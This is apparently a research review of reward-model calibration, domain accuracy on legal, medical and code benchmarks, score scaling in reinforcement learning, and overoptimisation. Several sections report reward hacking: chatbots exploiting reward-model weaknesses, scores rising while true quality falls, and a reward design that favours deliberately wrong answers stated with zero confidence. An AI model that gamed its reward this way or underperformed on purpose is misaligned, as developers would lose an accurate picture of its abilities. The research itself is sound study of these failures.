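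The 2.76% was measured after correction. Peng and colleagues used half of the benchmark to fit a curve with two adjustable numbers that turns margins into probabilities, then measured ECE on the other half. They had good reason to correct the margins, because their scores run only from 1 to 4 and the usual formula doesn't suit that range. The formula turns a margin of 0.2 into a probability of just 55%, but about half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and the reward model ordered 87% of those correctly. Still, the result shows only that the margins are easy to correct when the developer has labelled pairs from the same benchmark, not that the correction would hold for tax advice. Peng and colleagues also don't state whether they corrected ArmoRM's margins in the same way. If they didn't, the comparison is unfair.

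### Does calibration follow accuracy?

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in the benchmark has four answers, one of which is correct. They converted the four scores into a probability that each answer is the best one, and computed a single ECE for each model across all the categories they used. They then compared the models' ranking by ECE with their ranking by accuracy.

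The models' rankings by calibration and by accuracy agreed well but not perfectly. They agreed most for accuracy on safety and on spotting answers that miss the question, and least for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two categories comes in degrees, so confidence can rise and fall with it. In the other two, one small slip can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

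The study shows that a reward model's overall ECE is a poor guide to its accuracy on mathematics. This doesn't mean that reward models are worst calibrated on mathematics. The study has no separate ECE for mathematics, and the result could hold even if a model's confidence on mathematics were perfectly calibrated. A category with few prompts also has little influence on the overall ECE, which alone could weaken the link between overall ECE and accuracy on that category.

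The published formula for converting scores to probabilities divides each score by the sum of the four, but Bradley-Terry scores can be negative and need to be exponentiated first. This may be only an error in notation, but if the experiments used the formula as written, some of the "probabilities" would be meaningless.

### Tests that compare scores with a fixed scale

Balashankar and colleagues state that "reward models are typically miscalibrated", but they define calibration differently. They count a reward model as perfectly calibrated if each answer's score equals its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. As evidence, they compare scores with ranks on ten prompts, for a reward model trained on the helpful chat data that Zeng and colleagues also used.

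Taken literally, that standard can conflict with pairwise calibration. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the margin between two answers can't exceed 1, so the reward model can't predict a preference stronger than 73%. It would be badly underconfident on a prompt where nearly every judge prefers the best answer to the worst. So the test can show that the same gain in score can raise an answer's rank a lot on one prompt and only a little on another, but it can't show whether this reward model's preference probabilities are right.

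Peng and colleagues ran a more practical test of whether scores can be compared across prompts. They took 948 held-out conversations and measured how often a randomly chosen answer that the user liked outscored a randomly chosen answer, usually to a different prompt, that the user disliked. Their reward model did clearly better than several trained on preference pairs, as one would expect, since satisfaction levels determine the offset that preference pairs leave undetermined. But the test conversations came from the same source as their model's training data and were labelled by the same procedure, which gave their model an advantage.

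### Overconfidence on hard mathematics

The clearest evidence of overconfidence in a specialised field comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer. Developers often treat this score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Unlike a preference, that probability can be checked without judges. A tester has the chatbot finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it gets the right answer.

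Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the calibration of two process reward models, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, on MATH500, whose problems resemble the models' training data, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The scores tended to be too high. In some settings, there was a visible cluster of cases where the score was near 1 but the chatbot almost never reached the right answer. The overestimation was worse on the AIME problems and when a weaker chatbot was solving the problems.

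Some of this error is unavoidable if every chatbot gets the same score. Suppose that, from a certain step, a strong chatbot finishes correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The process reward model receives the same text and returns the same number for both, so the number must be wrong for at least one of them. Park and colleagues point out that the chance of success depends on the chatbot and on how it generates its answers, and the process reward model has no information about either.

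They care about calibration because they want to use the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each solution succeeds with probability p, then the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is:

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

Suppose the developer wants a 95% chance of at least one correct solution. If the score implies that p is 50%, five solutions are enough. But if the true p is 10%, five solutions give only a 41% chance, and the developer needs 29. Overconfidence therefore leads the developer to generate too few solutions for the problems that need the most.

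Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature didn't correct them adequately. Park and colleagues instead retrained the last layer to predict a range for a given chatbot's chance of success, using the observed success rates as labels. The developer can then plan with a cautious estimate, such as a value that the true chance should exceed nine times out of ten. This reduced the calibration error more than the standard corrections did. However, somebody has to generate and check many solutions for each chatbot, so the reward model no longer produces one score that applies to all its users.

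### Why these figures can't be ranked

The reported ECEs look comparable because they are all percentages from the same basic formula, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the reward model predicts | Test data | Correction or selection | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Which of two answers people preferred | Helpful and harmless chat | Reweighted training in the better case | 1.4% to 2.8% at 7 billion parameters |
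| LeVine and colleagues | Which of two summaries people preferred | English and translated summaries | None reported | 10.8% to 20.0% |
| *RewardUQ* | Which of two answers is better | RewardBench | Settings screened for low ECE | Typically below 10% |
| Peng and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | RM-Bench | Margins corrected on half the data | 2.8% |
| Thies and colleagues | Which of four answers is correct | RewardBench 2 | None reported | Varies by model |

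The table suggests that Peng and colleagues' reward model may be better calibrated than the ones in *RewardUQ*, but a correction fitted to RewardBench could also lower the calibration errors of the *RewardUQ* models. Comparisons are fairest within a single study, where every reward model is tested on the same pairs. But even *RewardUQ*, which covers the widest range of model sizes, builds all its reward models on one family of language models, Qwen 3.

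The measured error also depends on how many answers are counted. Suppose a reward model gives its favourite of four answers a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, and the favourite is correct 70% of the time. Counting only the favourites gives an error of 27 points. Thies and colleagues count all four predictions. On average, a quarter of these are 27 points too high and the rest are 9 points too low, so the ECE is 13.5%, half as large for the same reward model.

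The labels can make an even bigger difference. If people split 70–30 on every pair in a test and a reward model correctly predicts 70% each time, its ECE is zero when measured against individual votes. If the benchmark records only the majority's choice, the same model is right on every pair with 70% confidence, so its ECE is 30%. Such a benchmark therefore rewards certainty even where people disagree, and a reward model that accurately predicts the disagreement will look badly calibrated on it.

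## How well do general reward models judge specialised tasks?

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on different kinds of task far more often than its calibration. Accuracy can't show whether a model is calibrated, but it does set a lower limit on the calibration error. Gaps in different bins don't cancel, so the ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap:

ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

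If a reward model is right on 70% of legal pairs but its average confidence is 88%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 18 percentage points. A fall in accuracy probably creates such a gap, because confidence can fall less than accuracy, as it did for the translated summaries of LeVine and colleagues. But confidence may also fall by as much, and most accuracy tests don't report confidence, so a low score is only a reason to suspect miscalibration.

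Low accuracy can also come from disagreement among the experts who labelled the data. If experts split 70–30 on every pair of responses, no reward model can match more than 70% of their individual votes on average. A test in a specialised field is therefore hard to interpret unless its makers also measured how often the experts agreed.

### RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI published the original RewardBench in 2024 and a harder successor in 2025. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, describe 1,865 prompts in six categories:

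- Factuality (475 prompts): the wrong answers contain errors, some of them subtle.
- Precise instruction following (160): the answer must obey a rule such as avoiding the letter u, and a program checks whether it does.
- Mathematics (183): problems range from school physics to college calculus.
- Safety (450): the right answer correctly helps with a request or correctly refuses it.
- Focus (495): the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they miss the point of the real one.
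- Ties (102): the question has several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow".

About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. In every category except ties, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones. Random scores would succeed 25% of the time, so these figures aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the ties category, every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

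Four of the leading models show how much scores vary (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Maths | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 78.4 |
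| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 76.7 |

The last model scores almost 59 points higher on safety than on precise instructions. Part of this gap arises because the categories differ in how flawed their wrong answers are, as well as in domain. An answer with one stray "u" may be excellent in every other way, which makes it harder to spot than an answer that misses the point.

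The top-scoring model is good evidence against the critics. It comes from the family that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced, and is a single network with 8 billion parameters that outputs one number. Even so, it had the highest average of any model tested, came first in two categories and was less than a point behind the leader in safety. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, in every category except mathematics, where it trailed by 12 points.

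### Do benchmark scores predict the result of training?

Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, and got different results. For best-of-N, a small open chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question in a set of standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks. Scores in the mathematics category predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

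Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same chatbot with 17 reward models. The chatbot initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly the same level, about 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models gave clearly worse results. These came from a different base model than the chatbot or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the reward model itself.

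### Chinese law

None of the six categories covers a profession. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) tests reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law. The questions fall into five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (putting the events of a case in order), analysis (identifying what the parties dispute), decision (predicting a prison sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment).

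About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and the researchers scored the answers automatically. For predicted lengths of criminal sentences, they took one point off 100 for each month of error. For most other tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers against the rubric. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores, and five master's students in law checked the pairs, which took 560 hours. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if the student agreed with the automatic scores.

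The students were not practising lawyers. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time overall and 65% of the time on analysis, though the analysis figure is based on very few pairs. The filter may also favour general language models. On the tasks that Gemini marked, it kept a pair only if Gemini had ranked it correctly, so the benchmark leaves out pairs that Gemini got wrong and that similar models might also get wrong.

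Huang and colleagues tested nine fine-tuned reward models and 29 general language models, which they prompted to compare the two answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.7%. Fourteen general models beat the best fine-tuned reward model, which scored 78.3%. Seven of the nine reward models scored between 62% and 72%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the most robust judges of legal answers and that fine-tuned reward models transfer to law less reliably.

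However, none of the nine reward models has more than 8 billion parameters, while several of the general models have hundreds of billions. A fairer test of fine-tuning compares models of the same size. Seven of the reward models are named after a general model that the researchers also tested:

| Fine-tuned reward model | Accuracy | General model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | 78.3% | Qwen3-8B | 75.7% |
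| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | Qwen3-8B | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 68.9% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 68.2% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 67.0% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4% |

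The reward model did better in six of the seven comparisons. Most of the gaps are small, and each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so no single small gap is strong evidence. Still, there is no sign that fine-tuning on general preferences made these models worse at judging legal answers. The large general models probably did better because of their size.

A lead on a general benchmark may not carry over to law. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost five points on RewardBench 2 but lost to it by ten on the legal pairs.

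Model size also complicates a similar claim in *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that Skywork-Critic-70B, a specialised judge, scores 90% on the original RewardBench but only 66% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. But JudgeBench is harder for other models too. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model of the same size, scored 84% and 63%, so the specialised judge still led on JudgeBench, though by under three points instead of six. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, fits the claim better. It beat Llama-3.3-70B by four points on RewardBench but lost to it by seven on JudgeBench, where it scored 56%, not far above chance.

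Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges that score higher on their legal pairs are better at picking the best of several answers. A small language model wrote four answers to each of 100 legal questions from two other benchmarks, and ten of the judges each picked the best. The judges ranked in almost exactly the same order as on the legal pairs. Picking with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B raised it only to 51.3, and an older Skywork model lowered it slightly.

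### Medicine, code and images

Two of the tests in other fields used only prompted language models, so they can't show how trained reward models would do, but they do show how hard these tasks are to judge.

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,026 questions about medical images, with two answers to each. They kept only questions that most of the small models they tried got wrong. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy and relevance. Of the 32 models tested, OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models built for medicine averaged about 55%. Newer models might do better.

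Agreement among the doctors was high on the small sample that Ding and colleagues checked. Experts also agreed well on counselling. In *PRMB* (2026), three licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy compared 200 pairs of replies to a client, and they picked the reply that the benchmark counts as better in 86%, 92% and 94% of cases. Disagreement among experts is therefore not a general explanation for low scores in specialised fields, even one as personal as therapy.

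Code poses a different problem, because a judge may not be able to tell what a program will do by reading it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected about 4,700 votes from people who had run two programs and compared the results, then asked 15 language models to predict each vote as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 56.7% of the time without seeing the programs' output and 62.3% with it, including screenshots. On programs that draw diagrams, its accuracy rose from 55% to 72%. Thirteen of the 15 models improved when shown the output. The other two got worse by 8 to 11 points, apparently because they handled the extra material badly.

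For images, there are results from trained reward models. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports scores for two of them on VL-RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers to questions about pictures:

| Reward model | General questions | Spotting invented details | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 50.2% |

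Reasoning was the first model's worst category and the second model's best, so the domains where reward models score poorly differ from model to model.

Two reward models with the same overall score can differ within a domain. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two on separate halves of the same data. The models tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether an answer invented details. In another experiment, the researchers retrained a reward model on a chatbot's own answers, which an automatic checker had labelled. The new version was better at reducing invented details in captions, even though it scored lower on every reward benchmark.

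### Too few expert labels

The most obvious explanation for a reward model's poor results in a specialised field is that its training data contains little from that field. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs and saw that the data affected which domains the models handled well. One collection gave better results on safety and focus, the other on factuality, and combining them gave the best average for every base model.

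Small amounts of data can help too. Qian and colleagues adapted a judge with 200 to 500 labelled examples for each benchmark, drawn from related datasets. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench and by 1 to 2.5 percentage points on three other benchmarks.

More legal data didn't reliably produce a better legal reward model. Huang and colleagues made 39,000 legal preference pairs and trained two kinds of reward model on them. One kind outputs a score, and the other writes a comparison before giving its verdict.

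| Base model | Prompted, no extra training | Trained to output a score | Trained to write a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8% | 72.6% | 70.8% |

Training helped the weaker base model a lot. With the stronger one, the scoring model ended up worse than the untrained base model, and five points worse than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has the same base but wasn't trained specifically for law. This is evidence that the problem isn't simply a shortage of legal pairs. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of expert labels, because GPT-5.2 scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and about 33,000 of the pairs came from exam questions. Labels from lawyers on real cases might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include any.

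### Misleading surface features

A reward model can also learn a shortcut that works in chat but fails elsewhere. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) found an example in the length of legal answers. Its benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench, but it covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and language models supplied the labels. Each question comes with ten passages from a legal manual, and the chatbot should decline to answer if the passages don't contain the answer.

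When the passages don't contain the answer, the preferred refusals in this dataset average 12 tokens and the unsupported answers average 104. When the passages do contain it, the preferred answers average 94 tokens and the mistaken refusals 11. A judge that favours either long or short answers will therefore get one of the two groups wrong.

Franzone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs together with pairs from a general benchmark, and it reached 66.0%. When they rewrote the legal training pairs so that good and bad answers had similar lengths, the model reached 84.9%. Some of this gain may be due to the test, since they had balanced the lengths in the test pairs in the same way.

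On the general benchmark, an older Skywork reward model preferred the refusal only 2% of the time when the supplied text didn't contain the answer. Guessing would give 50%. The model had presumably learned that people prefer chatbots that attempt an answer. That preference is reasonable for casual chat, but it would reward a legal chatbot for making things up.

### Missing knowledge

A reward model can't recognise a wrong answer if its base language model lacks knowledge of the subject. Malik and colleagues found that, for mathematics, the choice of base model mattered far more than the preference data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good at mathematics, outperformed Llama-based ones ten times their size.

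The two Skywork models in the tables above show the same effect in law. The Llama version is almost six points better on RewardBench 2, but the Qwen version is seven points better on the legal pairs. The legal questions are in Chinese, so Qwen's lead may come at least partly from reading Chinese better, rather than from legal knowledge alone.

Huang and colleagues tested the importance of knowledge more directly by giving the judges a reference answer to each question. Qwen3-14B improved from 77.8% to 86.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8%. Qwen3-14B gained 14 points on knowledge questions but less than three on analysis, where a judge has to reason about facts it has been given. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the Qwen version of Skywork was also larger on knowledge (15 points) than on analysis (three).

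Knowing the law isn't enough to judge legal work well. LegalOne-8B, a language model trained for legal work, beat Qwen3-8B by seven points on knowledge questions but trailed it by 16 on writing, and was slightly worse overall. For a developer with an ordinary reward model, supplying reference answers looks more promising than switching to a legal model. But the six scoring models in the test accept only a question and an answer, so they would probably need retraining to use a reference. Supplying a reference also requires someone to have already worked out the right answer, which is rarely the case for a client's new question.

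## What does poor calibration do to the model being trained?

The harm depends on how the developer uses the score. Poor calibration does the least harm in best-of-N, because only the order of the scores matters. A reward model that predicts 99% where judges split 70–30 does no harm there if it ranks the answers correctly.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to poor calibration because it uses the size of the margins between scores as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different chatbots. If all the scores are stretched by the same factor, adjusting β, the weight of the penalty for drift, can cancel the effect. It can't do this if the scores are stretched in only one domain, because every domain shares the same β.

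### Scores on different scales

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a chat question at −1 and 1, and two answers to a legal question at −4 and 4. The margins are 2 and 8, which imply preference probabilities of 88% and 99.97%. If judges agree with the reward model 88% of the time on both kinds of question, the legal scores are four times too large.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts their scores into advantages. An answer's advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

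advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The table shows the effect of each version on the example and on a third prompt, a chat "near tie" whose two answers are almost equally good. The last column shows the result of dividing by a typical spread for the whole domain, here 1 for chat and 4 for law.

| Prompt | Scores | Subtract the mean | Also divide by the prompt's spread | Divide by the domain's spread instead |
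|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Law | −4, 4 | −4, 4 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Chat, near tie | −0.01, 0.01 | −0.01, 0.01 | −1, 1 | −0.01, 0.01 |

Subtracting the mean removes each prompt's arbitrary offset, but it gives law four times the weight of chat. Dividing by the prompt's spread gives the two equal weight. It also enlarges the near tie a hundredfold, so a difference that may be only noise in the reward model counts as much as a clear preference.

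*GoLongRL* (2026), which covers training on long documents, describes both problems. Its rewards come from formulas such as exact match with a reference answer, so mismatched scales can also affect rewards that aren't learned. *OneThinker* (2025), a model for reasoning about images and video, uses the remedy in the last column, keeping a running average of the spread for each task. This remedy requires the developer to know which task each prompt belongs to. It also treats every difference in scale as an error, even though legal answers might really vary more in quality than chat answers.

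*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) argues that all these methods only shift and stretch the scores, so an extreme score stays extreme. It replaces each score with a value based on its rank. Balashankar and colleagues also use ranks, which have a similar effect, and report less reward hacking with them. But ranks have the same weakness as dividing by the spread of the prompt's scores. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, their ranks still run from worst to best.

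### Overoptimisation

Rescaling scores can't fix a reward model that ranks answers in the wrong order, and ranking errors matter more the harder a developer optimises. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is probably both good and helped by an error that raised its score. On average, only half of its lead over a typical answer comes from higher quality.

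In this simple case, searching through more answers still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that beyond a certain point the score kept rising while the quality of the answers fell. This is called overoptimisation, and it means that the errors in real reward models are more harmful than those in the simple case.

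Human judgements would have cost too much for their experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and tracked the gold model's score. Two formulas fitted the results:

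best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000, the largest N in the experiment.

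Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original chatbot.

The small reward models were miscalibrated because they had learned from hard labels, so Gao and colleagues rescaled the models' scores after the experiments. They note that rescaling has no effect on best-of-N. Better-scaled margins therefore can't prevent overoptimisation. A reward model can be calibrated on the original chatbot's answers and still be overconfident about the answers that optimisation selects.

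*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the quality of answers as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of m draws beats the average by roughly s · √(2 log m). A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so it can't help a developer find anything better than the best of those. This gives an upper limit:

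gain in quality ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original chatbot can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm grows slowly with the number of comparisons, rising by at most 6.2 when they increase from 600 to 300,000.

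Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on datasets across this range, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fits were almost equally good. A straight line in M explained only 57%. The result held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. However, the researchers didn't use human labels, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers instead of training a chatbot.

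### Confident wording

Reward models can also overrate a particular style. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of the same RewardBench answer, one with a made-up confidence rating of 7 to 10 and the other with a rating of 0 to 3, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was bad.

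To see whether chatbots learn this bias, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and asked it to rate its confidence in its answers. The ECE in this table is for the chatbot's stated confidence, not the reward model's. The chatbot answered without first writing out its reasoning.

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Corrected reward model | Corrected reward calculation |
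|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.1% | 88.4% | 89.5% | 83.9% | 80.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8% | 17.3% | 22.2% | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1% | 42.5% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| Object counting | 50.5% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 47.9% | 44.1% |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1% | 40.8% | 49.5% | 38.5% | 33.2% |

Ordinary PPO lowered this chatbot's ECE on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. For a second chatbot, Mistral 7B, it raised ECE on five of the six, each time by less than two percentage points. The harm is clearer in the third column of figures, which is for training that included some prompts asking for a confidence rating. The biased reward model could then reward high ratings directly, and ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO on five tests.

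Both corrections reduced ECE below the ordinary PPO level on all six tests, with accuracy within three points. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second removes the confidence rating before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score:

new score = score + 2 · (score − running average) · (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so a chatbot earns more reward by stating high confidence when its answer scores above the running average and low confidence when it scores below. But that average covers many prompts, so the chatbot could be rewarded for sounding unsure about a good answer to a prompt with a low offset.

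Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding and removing the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates hedged from direct answers.

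A biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the same Skywork reward model, and its stated confidence and accuracy didn't change. Adding a penalty for long answers shortened them, but it also made the chatbot overconfident and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They attribute this to the penalty redirecting optimisation from length to confidence. If so, correcting one bias can activate another that previously did no visible harm.

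In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to make a chatbot overconfident directly, using a hand-written reward for agreeing with wrong answers and for confident language. Despite the title, the chatbot's ECE rose only from 9.7% to 10.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was short, and the chatbot had often corrected the wrong answers before it began, so longer or stronger training might have had more effect.

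Rewarding honest confidence can also encourage deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses twice the squared error of its stated confidence. On a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. On a question with an 80% chance of success, the honest attempt averages 0.48 points and is the better choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed rewards of this general kind reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions.

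### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy might show whether a reward model will train a good chatbot, even if calibration doesn't. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes.

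The best of the nine chatbots scored 1216 on the site's rating scale and the original Llama scored 1178, a gap that corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error. The chatbot trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

Accuracy at predicting human votes was the best single predictor of these results, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit weakness in any domain, which would support the critics' concern about specialised tasks. But accuracy on the wrong test can mislead, since the reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots.

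Measures of confidence, including a Brier score, predicted the results less well than accuracy did. This isn't strong evidence that calibration doesn't matter, because the measures assessed confidence about which of 20 chatbots was better overall, rather than which of two answers was better. The training also used only the order of the 16 scores, so badly scaled margins couldn't have affected it. Zeng and colleagues did find that reward models with lower ECE produced better chatbots, but their method also used only the order of the scores.

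Reinforcement learning uses the margins between scores, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a chatbot slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the chatbot's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such answers. If the variance is low, the chatbot gets almost the same reward whatever it writes, so training barely changes it. The paper proves that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 / variance^(1/3). Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

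Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true standard of quality in their experiments. They trained five reward models to imitate it and built a sixth by flattening ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, but the variance of its scores was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the imitations. It improved the chatbot's true quality more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imitation worked better than ArmoRM.

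After one training pass, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one whose scores the researchers deliberately flattened, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could cause reward hacking. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however flat its scores.

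The best reward model also depends on the chatbot, because the variance of the rewards depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with several public reward models and chatbots. This dependence may help explain why, in the RewardBench 2 experiments, some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results when they came from a different base model than the chatbot.

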